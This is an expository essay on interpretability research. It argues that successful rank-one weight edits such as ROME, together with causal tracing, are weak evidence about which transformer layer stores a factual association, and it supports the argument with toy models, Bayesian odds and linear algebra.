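# Why successful weight edits are weak evidence about where a language model stores a fact

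## Facts, layers and the argument from a successful edit

A language model is a neural network that takes in a text and gives a probability to every word that might come next. After "The Eiffel Tower is located in the city of", a good model gives a high probability to "Paris". The model learned this in training, which adjusted its weights, millions or billions of numbers, until it predicted text well. Something in those weights links the tower to the city, and researchers in interpretability, the study of how neural networks work inside, want to know where it is. They are curious about the mechanism, but they also have a practical reason. Models pick up facts that are wrong, biased or private, and these would be easier to correct if their location were known.

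*Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022) gives the best-known account of where a language model stores facts. The researchers traced the recall of facts to a band of middle layers, then changed the weights of one of those layers so that the model placed the Eiffel Tower in Rome. They took the successful edit as evidence that they had found where the model stores its facts.

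### The parts of a transformer

The models in question are transformers. A transformer cuts a text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector called its embedding. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers; GPT-2 XL, the model with 1.5 billion weights on which Meng and colleagues did most of their work, has 48. A layer does not replace the vector at a token's position. It adds something to it, and the running total at each position is the residual stream. Each layer makes two additions. Its attention part reads the residual streams at this position and at earlier ones and copies information across. Its MLP layer (also called the feed-forward layer) then works on each position separately. With $h$ for the residual stream at token $i$ after layer $l$, $a$ for the attention output and $m$ for the MLP output:

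$$h_i^{(l)} = h_i^{(l-1)} + a_i^{(l)} + m_i^{(l)}$$

The MLP layer has two matrices with a nonlinear function between them. The input matrix and the nonlinearity turn the residual stream into a longer vector, the hidden activation $k$. The output matrix $W$ then turns $k$ into $m = Wk$, the vector the layer adds to the residual stream.

Because the contributions add up, the stream carries only their sum, with no record of which layer supplied which part. Attention also cannot use later tokens, so what an MLP layer adds at the token "Tower" cannot depend on whether the rest of the sentence is about the tower's city, height or builder.

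Researchers in this area usually write a fact as a triple of subject, relation and object, such as (Eiffel Tower, is located in, Paris). Editing the fact means replacing the object, here changing Paris to Rome. Triples have a direction, and Meng and colleagues note that a sentence going from the landmark to its city needs a separate edit from one going from the city to its landmark.

### MLP layers as memories

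One can write the output of an MLP layer as a sum over its hidden neurons, where each neuron contributes its activation times its own column of $W$:

$$m = \sum_j k_j\, w_j$$

In *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020) interpret this sum as a lookup. They call a neuron's weights in the input matrix a key and its weights in the output matrix a value. An input that matches the key activates the neuron, which then adds its value to the stream.

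Geva and colleagues tested the idea on a 16-layer model trained on Wikipedia text. They picked ten neurons at random from each layer, 160 in all, and collected the 25 training passages that activated each one most strongly. Graduate students then looked for patterns that recurred in at least three of the 25. They found at least one for every neuron, and 3.6 on average. Patterns in the lower layers were mostly shallow, such as passages ending in the same word, while those in the upper layers had more to do with topic, such as television shows. To test the values, the researchers converted each into a ranking of the vocabulary and checked whether the top word was the one that followed the neuron's strongest training passage. This almost never happened in layers 1 to 10, but from layer 11 the rate rose to 3.5%, compared with 0.0004% by chance.

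These results are good evidence that neurons respond to recognisable patterns, but much weaker evidence that they store facts. None of the tests involved a fact triple, and a match rate of 3.5% leaves nearly all the neurons unmatched. Single neurons usually did not determine a layer's output either. A typical input activated between 10% and 50% of a layer's 4,096 neurons, and in at least 68% of cases the layer's top word differed from the top word of every neuron in it.

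The formula doesn't settle the matter either, because it fits any network of this shape. *The Dual Form of Neural Networks Revisited* (2022) credits the key–value reading to the inventors of the transformer and extends it to any linear layer trained by gradient descent, which one can rewrite in key–value form as a function of its training inputs. Even a layer with no information about towers would fit that description. The reading is still in use, and *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) introduces the MLP layer with the same sum, as one interpretation among others.

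Meng and colleagues used a different version, which goes back to the linear associative memory of the early 1970s. Kohonen (1972), in *Correlation Matrix Memories*, showed how one matrix can hold many pairs of vectors at once. To memorise a value $v$ under a key $k$, multiply the column $v$ by the row $k^\top$. The product is a matrix of rank one, which means that all its columns are multiples of a single vector. Add up one such matrix for each pair and, leaving out a scaling constant, the memory is

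$$M = \sum_p v_p k_p^\top$$

To recall a value, multiply $M$ by its key:

$$M k_r = v_r\,(k_r \cdot k_r) + \sum_{p \neq r} v_p\,(k_p \cdot k_r)$$

The first term is the desired value, scaled by the squared length of the key. The rest, which Kohonen called crosstalk, vanishes when the keys are at right angles to each other. Suppose instead that $M$ holds one pair for the Eiffel Tower and one for the Colosseum, and that their keys have length one and a dot product of 0.1. A query with the tower's key then returns the tower's value plus a tenth of the Colosseum's. Anderson (1972), in *A Simple Neural Network Generating an Interactive Memory*, derived the same sum from a model of nerve cells in which each connection changes in proportion to the product of the activity on its two sides. Kohonen (1973) then showed that the keys need only be linearly independent for exact recall to be possible,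 and that otherwise the matrix gives a least-squares approximation.

Meng and colleagues apply this last form to $W$. Their key is the whole hidden activation at the last token of the subject's name, and their value is the vector that $W$ returns for it. From here on, "key" and "value" have these meanings, not the per-neuron ones of Geva and colleagues, which other editing methods kept. The analogy is imperfect because Kohonen built his matrix out of pairs he had chosen, whereas $W$ came out of training. Any matrix can be split into rank-one pieces in infinitely many ways, so we can't tell from the algebra which piece, if any, is the fact about the tower.

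### Causal tracing

To find out which layers matter, Meng and colleagues ran the model three times on each prompt.

In the clean run they gave it "The Eiffel Tower is located in the city of", recorded every internal state, and noted the probability of "Paris"; call it $P$. In the corrupted run they added random noise to the embeddings of the subject's tokens, with a spread three times that of the embeddings themselves. The model now had only a blurred version of the name to work from, and the probability of "Paris" fell to $P_*$. The restored run used the same noise, except that at one token and one layer they overwrote the state with its recorded value from the clean run and let the rest of the computation proceed from there. If the probability climbs back to some $P_{\text{rest}}$, the restored state carried information that the answer depends on. The tracing effect of a state is the share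 of the lost probability that it brings back:

$$\text{tracing effect} = \frac{P_{\text{rest}} - P_*}{P - P_*}$$

Meng and colleagues report the numerator, which they call the indirect effect, and the denominator, the total effect, as separate figures.

Across 1,000 statements that GPT-2 XL completed correctly, the average probability of the right answer was 27.0% without noise and 8.47% with it, a reported total effect of 18.6 percentage points. Among single states in the middle of the network, the residual stream at the last token of the subject ("Tower") after layer 15, counting from 0, had the strongest effect.

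| What was restored, at the subject's last token | Gain in probability (points) | Share of the 18.6 points lost |
|---|---|---|
| Residual stream after layer 15 | 8.7 | 47% |
| MLP outputs, ten neighbouring layers | 6.6 | 35% |
| Attention outputs, ten neighbouring layers | 1.6 | 9% |

The lower two rows show the effect of restoring ten layers at a time. Meng and colleagues did this because restoring the output of one MLP layer alone generally had a negligible effect, and they concluded that the decisive information builds up over several layers. The figure of 6.6 points is for a window centred on layer 17, so the whole effect can't be attributed to any single layer in it.

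As expected, a second region of strong effects appeared in the last layers at the last token of the prompt, just before the prediction. Attention mattered more there. The new finding was the early region, in the middle layers at the end of the subject's name. To test it, Meng and colleagues restored a state as before but froze the MLP outputs at that token at their corrupted values. States in the lowest layers then lost their effect, while states in higher layers kept most of theirs. So a clean state in the lowest layers helps only through the MLP layers after it, which have made their contribution by the upper middle layers. Freezing the attention outputs instead produced no such gap.

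The averages hide differences between prompts. For "Windows Media Player" the decisive token was "Windows", for "Mitsubishi Electric" it was "Mitsubishi", and for some prompts no token in the name stood out. The overall pattern recurred in GPT-J (6 billion weights, 28 layers) and GPT-NeoX (20 billion weights, 44 layers), though the peak layers differed between models. Attention in the first layers mattered more in these two models than in GPT-2 XL, and Meng and colleagues allow that attention weights may play a larger part in storage in these models. Causal tracing also has weaknesses as a guide to location. The most obvious is that a restored residual stream contains everything that earlier layers have added to it.

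Meng and colleagues hypothesised from the traces that MLP layers in the middle of the network take in a representation of the subject and output properties the model has memorised about it. In their account, these outputs accumulate in the residual stream at the subject's last token, and attention in higher layers copies the result to the end of the prompt. Meng and colleagues also conjectured that any fact "could be equivalently stored in any one of the middle MLP layers", which matters for what an edit can prove.

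### From the edit to the claim

Meng and colleagues tested the hypothesis with Rank-One Model Editing (ROME). The method takes the hidden activation for "Eiffel Tower", averaged over a set of short contexts, as the key. It then searches for a value that leads the model to answer "Rome", with a penalty for changing what the model predicts after "Eiffel Tower is a". Finally, it adds a rank-one matrix to the $W$ of a single layer, so that the key returns the new value and other keys return nearly what they did before. They tested ROME on CounterFact, their set of 21,919 false statements, making one edit at a time to layer 18 of GPT-2 XL. Over 7,500 test cases, the false object became more probable than the true one in 100.0% of cases, and in 96.4% when they reworded the prompt. For neighbouring subjects, which share the original object (the Louvre is also in Paris), the true answer remained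 more probable than the false one 75.4% of the time, against 78.1% in the unedited model. Ordinary fine-tuning of one layer also reached 100.0% on the prompt itself, but the true answer remained more probable for only 40.4% of the neighbours. The edited model's continuations also fit the new fact, for example by placing the tower across from St. Peter's Basilica.

As an editing result this was strong. What it says about storage depends on an argument, which one can lay out in five steps.

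1. Causal tracing points to layer L. Restoring states around L at the subject's last token brings back a large share of the right answer's probability, and MLP outputs account for most of that share.
2. A rank-one update to $W$ at layer L, which makes the subject's key return a new value, changes the answer from Paris to Rome.
3. The new answer survives rewording and leaves neighbouring facts mostly alone, so the update changed the fact and not just one sentence.
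4. An update at L could do this only if the model was already using a key–value pair at L to produce the old answer.
5. Therefore the fact (Eiffel Tower, is located in, Paris) was a key–value pair in the weights of layer L before anyone touched them.

Step 5 is the storage claim. Meng and colleagues do not write out step 4, but they need something like it to get from an editing result to a statement about the unedited model. They state both a weaker and a stronger conclusion. In the introduction, they write that their evaluations confirm that middle MLP layers "can store" facts, which follows from the edit almost by definition. Later they set out to confirm that facts "are indeed stored" in those layers, and they end that discussion by suggesting that they have "an accurate understanding not only of *where* factual associations are stored, but also *how*". On the paper's web page, they describe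 memories as rank-one slices of the weights and add, "Experiments confirm this view".

Later papers reuse this reasoning. *Trace and Edit Relation Associations in GPT* (2024) applies it to relations instead of subjects, using a trace to pick the fifth MLP layer and making a rank-one update there. MEMIT, which grew out of ROME, can write up to 10,000 facts into a model, according to *Editing Common Sense in Transformers* (2023). *Representation Shattering in Transformers* (2024) counts MEMIT and the later AlphaEdit and PMET among the methods that make assumptions about how models store facts in their weights. To check those assumptions, the paper runs a causal trace on a two-layer toy model, finds higher scores for the first MLP layer, and makes its edits there. None of this tests step 4 again, because a successful edit at the layer the trace picked is compatible with step 4 being either true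 or false.

The edit could succeed even if the fact is not stored at layer L. Suppose that other layers supply "Paris", each adding a little to the residual stream, and that layer L contributes nothing towards it. An update at L can still add a vector that pushes hard towards "Rome". Attention in later layers reads only the sum, so if the push is strong enough, the model outputs "Rome". The same would happen with reworded prompts, since they contain the same subject and so produce nearly the same key, while the neighbours would be mostly unaffected because their keys differ. Steps 2 and 3 would come out as they did in the experiment. A successful edit is therefore evidence that the fact is stored at L only to the extent that success is more likely when the fact is there than when it is somewhere else.

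Meng and colleagues had a partial reply, which is their best evidence for step 4. They ran ROME at different layers and tokens and found that edits worked best at the subject's last token, with generalisation peaking at layer 18, close to the centre of the MLP effect found by tracing. When they instead changed attention weights around layer 33, the model repeated the new sentence about Rome but reverted to France when the question changed. If an edit could succeed anywhere, it is not obvious why edits should work best near the location that tracing identified.

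The match is between averages, though. Middle layers are good places to edit, and restoration has large effects there, but both could be true of middle layers whatever any one of them holds. To support the claim that layer 18 stores a fact about the Eiffel Tower, the two measures would have to agree fact by fact, so that when tracing points to a different layer for another fact, the edit works better there too. The conjecture that any middle layer could hold any fact weakens the inference further, because it implies that an edit at layer 18 should succeed even if training had put the fact in layer 12. For these reasons, researchers who doubted the inference challenged step 4, mainly by making the same edit in places where nothing suggested that the fact was stored.

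## Saying what "stored at this layer" means before testing it

The sentence "the model stores this fact at layer L" can mean at least four things, and a test of one may have no bearing on the others. For the Eiffel Tower they are:

- The activations at L carry the fact. On a normal run, the residual stream after L contains information from which later layers produce "Paris".
- The model needs the weights of L to recall the fact. Without L's contribution it no longer answers "Paris".
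- The weights of L contain a separable key–value term for the fact. Training wrote into $W$ something like $v k^\top$, which returns a "Paris" vector for the tower's key and very little for other keys.
- L is a good place to change the fact. An update to its weights makes the model answer "Rome", even when the question is reworded, and leaves neighbouring facts alone.

The storage claim, step 5 of the argument above, is the claim about a key–value term. But causal tracing measures what activations carry, and ROME measures how well one can change the fact.

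### A toy model in which the claims come apart

Suppose a 28-layer model keeps a score for each city in the residual stream at the token "Tower". Attention reads the scores after layer 20, and the model answers with the highest-scoring city. London starts with 5 points, so a model with no information about the tower would answer "London".

Suppose first that layer 12 adds 12 points to Paris when it receives the tower's key, and that no other layer adds anything. All four claims are then true of layer 12. At layer 18, the stream still contains the 12 points, so the activations there carry the fact, and a trace that restores them recovers the answer. But layer 18 added none of those points, and the model would still answer "Paris" without layer 18's weights. Even so, editing layer 18 to add 20 points to Rome for the tower's key makes Rome win 20 to 12. The same edit works at layer 8, where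 the stream contains nothing about Paris yet.

Six layers could also share the fact, with layers 10 to 15 each adding 2 points to Paris. Each of these layers contains a key–value term, but the model doesn't need any particular one. Without layer 12, Paris still has 10 points, and London wins only if at least four of the six are removed. If noise wipes out all six contributions in a trace, restoring the output of layer 12 gives Paris only 2 points, while restoring all six brings the answer back, much as in Meng and colleagues' traces. An edit at layer 12 replaces its 2 points for Paris with 20 for Rome, so Rome wins by 20 to 10. The same edit at layer 18, which holds none of the fact, also makes the model answer "Rome", by 20 to 12.

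A model can also need a layer that contains nothing about Paris. Suppose layer 3 combines "Eiffel" and "Tower" into a single name that every later lookup starts from. Without layer 3, the model would lose the tower's height and builder as well as its city. Conversely, training may have left a key–value term for the tower in layer 25, after attention has read the scores. The term is in the weights, but removing or editing it changes nothing.

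The claims therefore differ in what they predict:

| Claim about layer L | Tracing | Ablation | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Its activations carry the fact | Restoring the stream after L brings the answer back | No prediction, since earlier layers may have supplied the fact | No prediction |
| The model needs its weights | Restoring earlier states does not help while L's output stays corrupted | The answer disappears | No prediction |
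| Its weights contain a key–value term | Restoring L's MLP output helps, if later layers use it | The answer weakens, and disappears if no other layer supplies enough of it | Edits work at L, if later layers read its output; no prediction for other layers |
| It is a good place to change the fact | No prediction | No prediction | Edits work, survive rewording and spare neighbours |

A successful edit at L directly confirms that L is a good place to change the fact. Any other conclusion needs a further assumption. To infer that the activations carried "Paris", we have to assume that edits work only where the old answer was already in the stream, and layer 8 shows how that can fail. To infer that the model needed L's weights, we have to assume that no other layer could have supplied the answer. To infer a key–value term, we need step 4, the assumption that an update can't create a working pair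 where there was none before.

### How researchers have separated the meanings

Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) argue in *Does Localization Inform Editing?* that causal tracing is used to find where representations carry factual information during a run, whereas editing requires knowing where to intervene. If these are different questions, they argue, a successful edit adds no support to a localisation result. They suggest that an edit at one layer can override what other layers have accumulated, and state their hypothesis as "Many layers could store a fact, and it happens that some do."

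*Does Localization Inform Editing?* says that many facts are stored outside the layers that ROME edits, but this is based on tracing that restores MLP outputs five layers at a time. The paper compares tracing effects with edit success, and neither directly measures the weights, so its use of "stored" needs some care.

*Deep Learning Models Also Recall Features* (2026) draws a related distinction by comparing the features active during a run to occurrent beliefs, which a person has in mind at the moment, and the associations in the weights to dispositional beliefs, which surface only when something triggers them. A trace works on activations, so it can show that an association surfaced but not which weights it came from.

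A layer can carry a fact in a weaker or a stronger sense, because information can be present in activations without the model using it. *Single-Position Intervention Fails* (2026) reports an extreme case, though for tasks inferred from examples in the prompt rather than for facts. A probe, a classifier trained to read information out of activations, identified the task with 100% accuracy, yet intervening at a single position transferred the task in 0% of cases. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) also cautions researchers to consider carefully what follows from the presence of information in a network.

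The claim that a model needs a layer is the hardest to pin down. In *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process*, Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg (2026) looked for a minimal path for each of 2,000 CounterFact prompts per model in LLaMA 3.1 8B (32 layers) and Qwen3 8B (36 layers). A minimal path is a set of layers that is enough to turn the subject's embedding into a representation the model can answer from, but is no longer enough if any layer is dropped. For "The mother tongue of Angela Merkel is", they fed the layers outside the path activations from the same prompt about Bill Gates. If the model still answered "German", it did not need those layers.

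The paths averaged 5.91 layers in LLaMA and 7.97 in Qwen, counting the embedding as one. When Hochman and colleagues let the search continue into later layers, it found a different working path for 80.1% of the prompts in LLaMA and 82.7% in Qwen. A layer can thus be necessary on one path without being necessary for the model as a whole, so the claim that a model needs layer L is incomplete without specifying what the other layers are allowed to do. The first path's final representation was also only sometimes enough to produce the right answer. When the researchers fed it to all later layers while the earlier ones processed the other subject, the model gave the right answer in 55.5% of cases in LLaMA and 44% in Qwen.

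Hochman and colleagues conclude that models store a fact across the weights of several layers. They may well be right, but their experiment shows something weaker. By their own description, a layer on a minimal path may extract part of the answer from the weights, prepare the subject's representation for extraction, or convert the result into a usable form. A layer that only prepares or converts is like layer 3 in the toy model, which the model needs although it holds nothing about Paris. Hochman and colleagues also leave open whether the later paths are used on a normal run or are remnants of training.

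It may not even be clear what counts as one fact. Elhelo, Globerson and Geva (2026), in *LMs as Task-Specific Knowledge Bases*, asked whether a model relies on the same weights when the same fact comes up in a different format, such as an open question or a multiple-choice one. For each pairing of a fact with a format they searched for a small set of neurons and attention heads that met three conditions:

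- Necessity: removing the set spoils the answer.
- Sufficiency: restoring the set's activations brings the answer back after placeholders have replaced the subject's name.
- Specificity: neither intervention affects other facts in the same format, or the same fact in other formats.

They found such sets in all four models they studied. But the search penalised components that several formats share, so it would have missed a common store if there was one. Their other experiment, which avoids this problem, followed a 7-billion-weight model, OLMo-3-7B, through 105 checkpoints of its training. If all formats drew on one store, then once the model had learned a fact in one format, it should be able to use that fact in any other format it had generally mastered. In 47.9% of 1,031 pairings, it could not do so by the expected checkpoint. Someone judging an edit may therefore need to specify a question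 format when referring to "the layer where the model stores the capital of France".

One response to such results is to stop assuming that "storage" has a single meaning in a distributed network. *From Observation to Intervention* (2026), which compares memory in brains and in language models, argues that a region or a layer may help to retrieve a memory without storing all of it, and recommends studying memory at several levels instead of looking for one location. On this view, asking which layer stores a fact may be a mistake, because the fact could depend on many layers together.

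The meanings can coincide. *Repeated Shared Access Enables Grokking* (2026) describes a model with an addressable memory, in which one site dominates the recall of each tested fact. Suppressing that site throughout cut recall to a mean of 0.169, while suppressing a wrong site left it at 1.000. The model also used the same site when it needed the fact for the second step of a longer question. For that model, "stored at this site" is straightforward. Whether the same is true of GPT-2 XL depends on how training arranged its weights.

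What "stored at this layer" needs to mean depends on the purpose. *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?* (Wang and Veitch, 2025) describes a range of standards. The weakest requires only that an edit at the location can change the behaviour, which a successful edit proves by definition. The strongest requires the location to be unique or at least necessary, as it would have to be for someone to monitor a behaviour by watching a few components. Wang and Veitch allow for useful standards in between, but see none that a location could meet if it were no better than a randomly chosen one. The weakest standard is enough for an engineer who only wants to correct a wrong date, but not for someone who has to guarantee that a model no longer holds a private address, because another layer may still supply it.

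### How far a successful edit should change one's mind

Suppose that the meaning is settled and $S$ is the storage claim, that the weights of layer L hold the fact as a key–value term. Let $E$ be the observation that an edit at L works. Bayes' rule, written in odds, gives

$$\frac{P(S \mid E)}{P(\text{not } S \mid E)} = \frac{P(S)}{P(\text{not } S)} \times \frac{P(E \mid S)}{P(E \mid \text{not } S)}$$

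The last factor is the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable a successful edit is if the fact is stored at L than if it is not. A ratio of 1 means that a successful edit is no evidence about whether the fact is stored at L.

A hypothetical model has 28 layers, exactly one of which stores the fact, and we have no reason to favour any of them. The prior probability that layer L stores it is 1 in 28, or about 3.6%, which gives odds of 1 to 27. If edits work 90% of the time at the right layer and 10% of the time at a wrong one, the likelihood ratio is 9, so a successful edit at L raises the odds to 9 to 27 and the probability to 25%. If edits instead work 85% of the time at a wrong layer, the ratio is about 1.06, and a success raises the probability only to about 3.8%.

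A better editing method would not help much in the second case. Even if edits at the right layer always succeeded, the ratio would be only 1/0.85, or about 1.18, and the probability 4.2%. Reaching even odds from this prior would take a ratio of 27. With 90% success at the right layer, edits at a wrong layer would then have to fail about 97% of the time.

Researchers usually edit a layer because a trace has already pointed to it, so they may start from a higher prior. If the trace justifies a 25% probability that the layer stores the fact, and edits succeed 90% of the time when the layer stores it and 85% of the time when it doesn't, a successful edit raises the probability to 26%. Nearly all the confidence comes from the trace, and how well tracing effects indicate what the weights contain is a separate question.

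Stricter tests of an edit, such as rewording the prompt or checking neighbouring facts, strengthen the evidence only if edits at the wrong layer fail them more often than edits at the right layer. Repeating the experiment on a thousand other facts doesn't help either, because each success is equally weak evidence about where a different fact is stored.

The success rate at wrong layers is therefore the important number, and one can estimate it without knowing where the fact is. If only one layer out of 28 stores the fact and an experimenter edits each layer in turn, 27 of the 28 edits will be at wrong layers, so the average success rate will be close to the rate for wrong layers. When Hase and colleagues edited a range of layers in GPT-J, which has 28, the average rewrite score (the gain in the new answer's probability, as a share of the largest possible gain) was above 96% everywhere except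 at the last layer. That is much closer to the 85% case than to the 10% one.

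## Why a rank-one update can install a fact in almost any layer

When an MLP layer's output matrix $W$ receives the key $k$ for "Eiffel Tower", it returns some vector $Wk$. Suppose an editor wants it to return a different vector $v$, one that makes the rest of the model answer "Rome". Take any vector $b$ as long as $k$, provided that the dot product $b^\top k$ is not zero, and replace $W$ with

$$W' = W + \frac{(v - Wk)\,b^\top}{b^\top k}$$

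Multiplying by $k$ gives

$$W'k = Wk + (v - Wk)\,\frac{b^\top k}{b^\top k} = v$$

The old output, $Wk$, cancels, so the layer now returns exactly $v$. The added term has rank one because it is a column vector, $v - Wk$, times a row vector, $b^\top$, divided by a number.

The proof uses no property of $W$, so the edited layer would return $v$ whether the matrix held the tower's city, only other facts, or random numbers. The update can write a key–value pair itself, which undercuts the assumption in step 4 that an edit needs an existing one. Whether the new output then changes the model's answer depends on the later layers, not on what $W$ held before.

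The same formula gives the effect on any other key $q$:

$$W'q = Wq + s(q)\,(v - Wk), \qquad s(q) = \frac{b^\top q}{b^\top k}$$

The number $s(q)$ scales the change for each key $q$. It is 1 for the tower's key, 0 for keys at right angles to $b$, and some other value for the rest. So $b$ determines which inputs receive the change, and $v$ determines what the change is.

### Editing a layer that returned nothing

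A small case shows both the success and its price. Let

$$W = \begin{pmatrix}1&0&0\\0&1&0\end{pmatrix}, \qquad k = (0,0,1), \qquad v = (0,5)$$

The key $k$ selects the third column of $W$, which is all zeros, so the layer returned $(0,0)$ for $k$ before the edit. With $b = k$, the update changes the bottom right entry of $W$ to 5, so the layer now returns $(0,5)$.

The edit also changes the outputs for keys that overlap with $k$. The key $(0, 0.6, 0.8)$ used to return $(0, 0.6)$. Its switch value is 0.8, so the edit adds 80% of the new vector to its output, which becomes $(0, 4.6)$. The editor can prevent this by choosing $b = (0, -4/3, 1)$ instead. The dot product of $b$ with $k$ is still 1, but its dot product with $(0, 0.6, 0.8)$ is $-0.8 + 0.8 = 0$, so that key still returns $(0, 0.6)$. However, this choice changes the output for $(0,1,0)$ from $(0,1)$ to $(0,-5.67)$.

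No choice of $b$ leaves the outputs for both of these keys unchanged, because $k$ is a combination of the two: it equals $1.25 \times (0, 0.6, 0.8) - 0.75 \times (0,1,0)$. A vector at right angles to both would also be at right angles to $k$, and the formula would divide by zero. Kohonen's condition of linear independence therefore determines whether one can write a new pair without changing the outputs for other keys, but one can write the pair either way.

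### ROME's choice of b

ROME uses $b = C^{-1}k$, where $C$ is the second-moment matrix of the keys, the average of $q q^\top$ over a large sample of keys $q$. Meng and colleagues estimated $C$ from 100,000 hidden activations that GPT-2 XL produced on Wikipedia articles, including every token and not just the names of subjects.

To see what this choice achieves, take the squared change in output for each key in the sample and average over the sample. By the formula for $W'q$, the result is

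$$\|v - Wk\|^2 \; \frac{b^\top C\, b}{(b^\top k)^2}$$

Setting $b = C^{-1}k$ minimizes this, leaving $\|v - Wk\|^2 / (k^\top C^{-1} k)$. The denominator is large when $k$ points in a direction that ordinary keys rarely take. Editing the output for an unusual key therefore changes the layer's other outputs less than editing the output for a key that resembles many others.

Meng and colleagues derive the same formula differently. They assume that $W$ is already the best least-squares memory for some set of old keys and old values, and then find the best memory that also returns $v$ on $k$. The old values cancel in the derivation, so the final formula contains only $W$, $k$, $v$ and $C$. Because the derivation above gives the same formula without assuming that $W$ is a memory of anything, the fact that the formula works does not support their assumption.

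In the small case, suppose the sample contains the keys $(1,0,0)$, $(0,1,0)$ and $(0, 0.6, 0.8)$ once each. Scaled so that $b^\top k = 1$, ROME's choice is then about $(0, -0.35, 1)$. It spreads the damage over the two keys that overlap with the edit:

| Choice of $b$ | Output for $k$ | Output for $(0, 0.6, 0.8)$ | Output for $(0,1,0)$ | Total squared change over the sample |
|---|---|---|---|---|
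| Before the edit | (0, 0) | (0, 0.6) | (0, 1) | – |
| $(0, 0, 1)$, which is $k$ | (0, 5) | (0, 4.6) | (0, 1) | 16 |
| $(0, -4/3, 1)$ | (0, 5) | (0, 0.6) | (0, −5.67) | 44.4 |
| $(0, -0.35, 1)$, ROME's choice | (0, 5) | (0, 3.54) | (0, −0.76) | 11.8 |

If $(0, 0.6, 0.8)$ appeared a hundred times in the sample instead of once, the vector ROME uses would shift to about $(0, -1.30, 1)$, and the output for that key would barely change, from $(0, 0.6)$ to $(0, 0.71)$. The method protects keys that are common in Wikipedia text, whether or not they relate to facts.

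### Finding the new value

The algebra works for any $v$, including useless ones. The vector that makes the model say "Rome" has to come from somewhere, and in ROME it comes from gradient descent through the rest of the model. Before touching any weights, the procedure runs the prompt and replaces the layer's output at the token "Tower" with a trial vector $z$. It then adjusts $z$ to reduce

$$\mathcal{L}(z) = -\log P(\text{Rome} \mid z) + \lambda\, D(z)$$

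where $D(z)$ measures how far the predictions after "Eiffel Tower is a" have moved from those of the unedited model. Meng and colleagues set $\lambda$ to 100, allowed at most 20 steps, and stopped early once the loss fell to 0.05. A loss that low means that the model gives "Rome" a probability of about 95% or more, averaged over several contexts. On a single graphics card, the whole edit of GPT-2 XL takes about two seconds.

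The matrix $W$ plays almost no part in this. Since $z$ replaces the layer's output at that token, the first term would be the same whether the layer had returned "Paris", noise or nothing. $W$ enters only through the second term, which is meant to keep the model treating the Eiffel Tower as a tower.

The search depends on the layers after the edited one. These layers determine which vectors at the end of a subject's name lead the model to answer "Rome", and the search finds such a vector by passing gradients back through them. A successful search therefore shows that the later layers can turn some vector at "Tower" into the answer "Rome", but it gives no information about where the original answer, "Paris", came from.

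### What the edit needs in order to work

The answer changes only if three things hold.

First, the layer needs a distinct key for the subject, and that key has to recur whenever the subject does. If the Eiffel Tower's key resembles those of other towers, the edit is still possible, but it also changes the layer's outputs for those towers. The key also varies with the words before the name, so ROME averages it over 20 texts with short random prefixes. When Meng and colleagues used only the bare name, their combined score for success, rewording and neighbours fell from 89.2 to 86.1. This condition concerns the layer's input, so any layer that receives a distinct representation of the Eiffel Tower can meet it.

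Second, there must be a direction that later layers respond to. In *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) state the first two conditions for any intervention that changes an activation along one direction. The activation's value along that direction must vary across inputs, and changing it must be able to change the output. They note that these two properties can come from unrelated parts of the activation, and conclude that a rank-one edit can succeed even if the edited weights don't store the fact.

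Third, enough attention layers have to come after the edited layer. The edit changes the residual stream at "Tower", but the model predicts the city at the last token of the prompt, "of", so some later attention layer must copy the change to that token.

The third condition explains why edits at the last layer fail. Attention in that layer runs before the MLP layer or alongside it, and no other layer follows, so whatever the last MLP layer adds at "Tower" can affect only the prediction of the word right after "Tower". The probability of "Rome" after "in the city of" therefore does not depend on $z$, the gradient of the first term is exactly zero, and the search cannot raise that probability. An exception would be a prompt that ends with the subject's name. Hase and colleagues found high rewrite scores everywhere in GPT-J except at the last layer, which is the pattern we would expect from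 the model's architecture wherever the facts are stored.

It is less clear that the edit will work in the first layers. When a name has several tokens, attention must bring information about "Eiffel" to the position of "Tower" before the key there can distinguish the Eiffel Tower from the Tower of London. This may take a layer or two. After that, the edit can add the same vector at many depths, because a vector added to the residual stream stays there unless a later layer cancels it.

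### A steering vector with a switch

In the formula for $W'q$, the layer adds a fixed vector, $v - Wk$, in proportion to $s(q)$. Researchers call a fixed vector added to a model's activations a steering vector. Wang and Veitch write a rank-one weight update as a steering vector whose strength depends on the input. ROME's update is thus a steering vector that the subject's name switches on.

This matters for the storage claim because steering changes no weights. Suppose we add $v - Wk$ to the stream at "Tower" after layer 8 and the model then answers "Rome". This shows that later layers respond to the vector, but it doesn't show what the weights of layer 8 contain, since we supplied the vector ourselves. A rank-one edit adds the same vector in the same place, so its success also shows only that later layers respond to it.

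In *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning* (2025), Wang, Engels and colleagues ran an experiment that comes close to the worked example, because it installs a fact about a name that no layer had an entry for. They gave a real city a made-up codename, such as "City 12345", and trained Gemma 3 12B on distances and compass directions between the codename and other cities. They then tested whether the model could name the city and answer further questions about it. In one version, they left the weights unchanged and trained a single vector, which they added to one MLP layer's output only at the codename's tokens. This worked at least as well as a trained weight update to a single layer.

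Wang and colleagues suggest that the model already has a representation of the real city that its later layers can use, and that the vector moves the codename's representation towards it. Their results fit this explanation only loosely. In a similar task, where the codename stands for a numerical function, they subtracted the activations for the codename from those for the real function to get the obvious candidate for the vector. The trained vectors had little similarity to this candidate, or to each other when trained from different random seeds. Many different vectors at one place can therefore have much the same effect, so it is hard to interpret any of them as the entry that the layer had been using.

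The function task also illustrates the need for later attention. When the vector had to act from the codename's position, early layers worked well and late layers did poorly, and the best layer for the function $3x+2$ was layer 2. In a separate task from the same study, the model was trained to prefer risky choices and the vector was added at the last token before the answer. The best layer there was 22, and the vector's effect didn't have to move to another position. The two tasks differ in other ways too, so the contrast is only suggestive.

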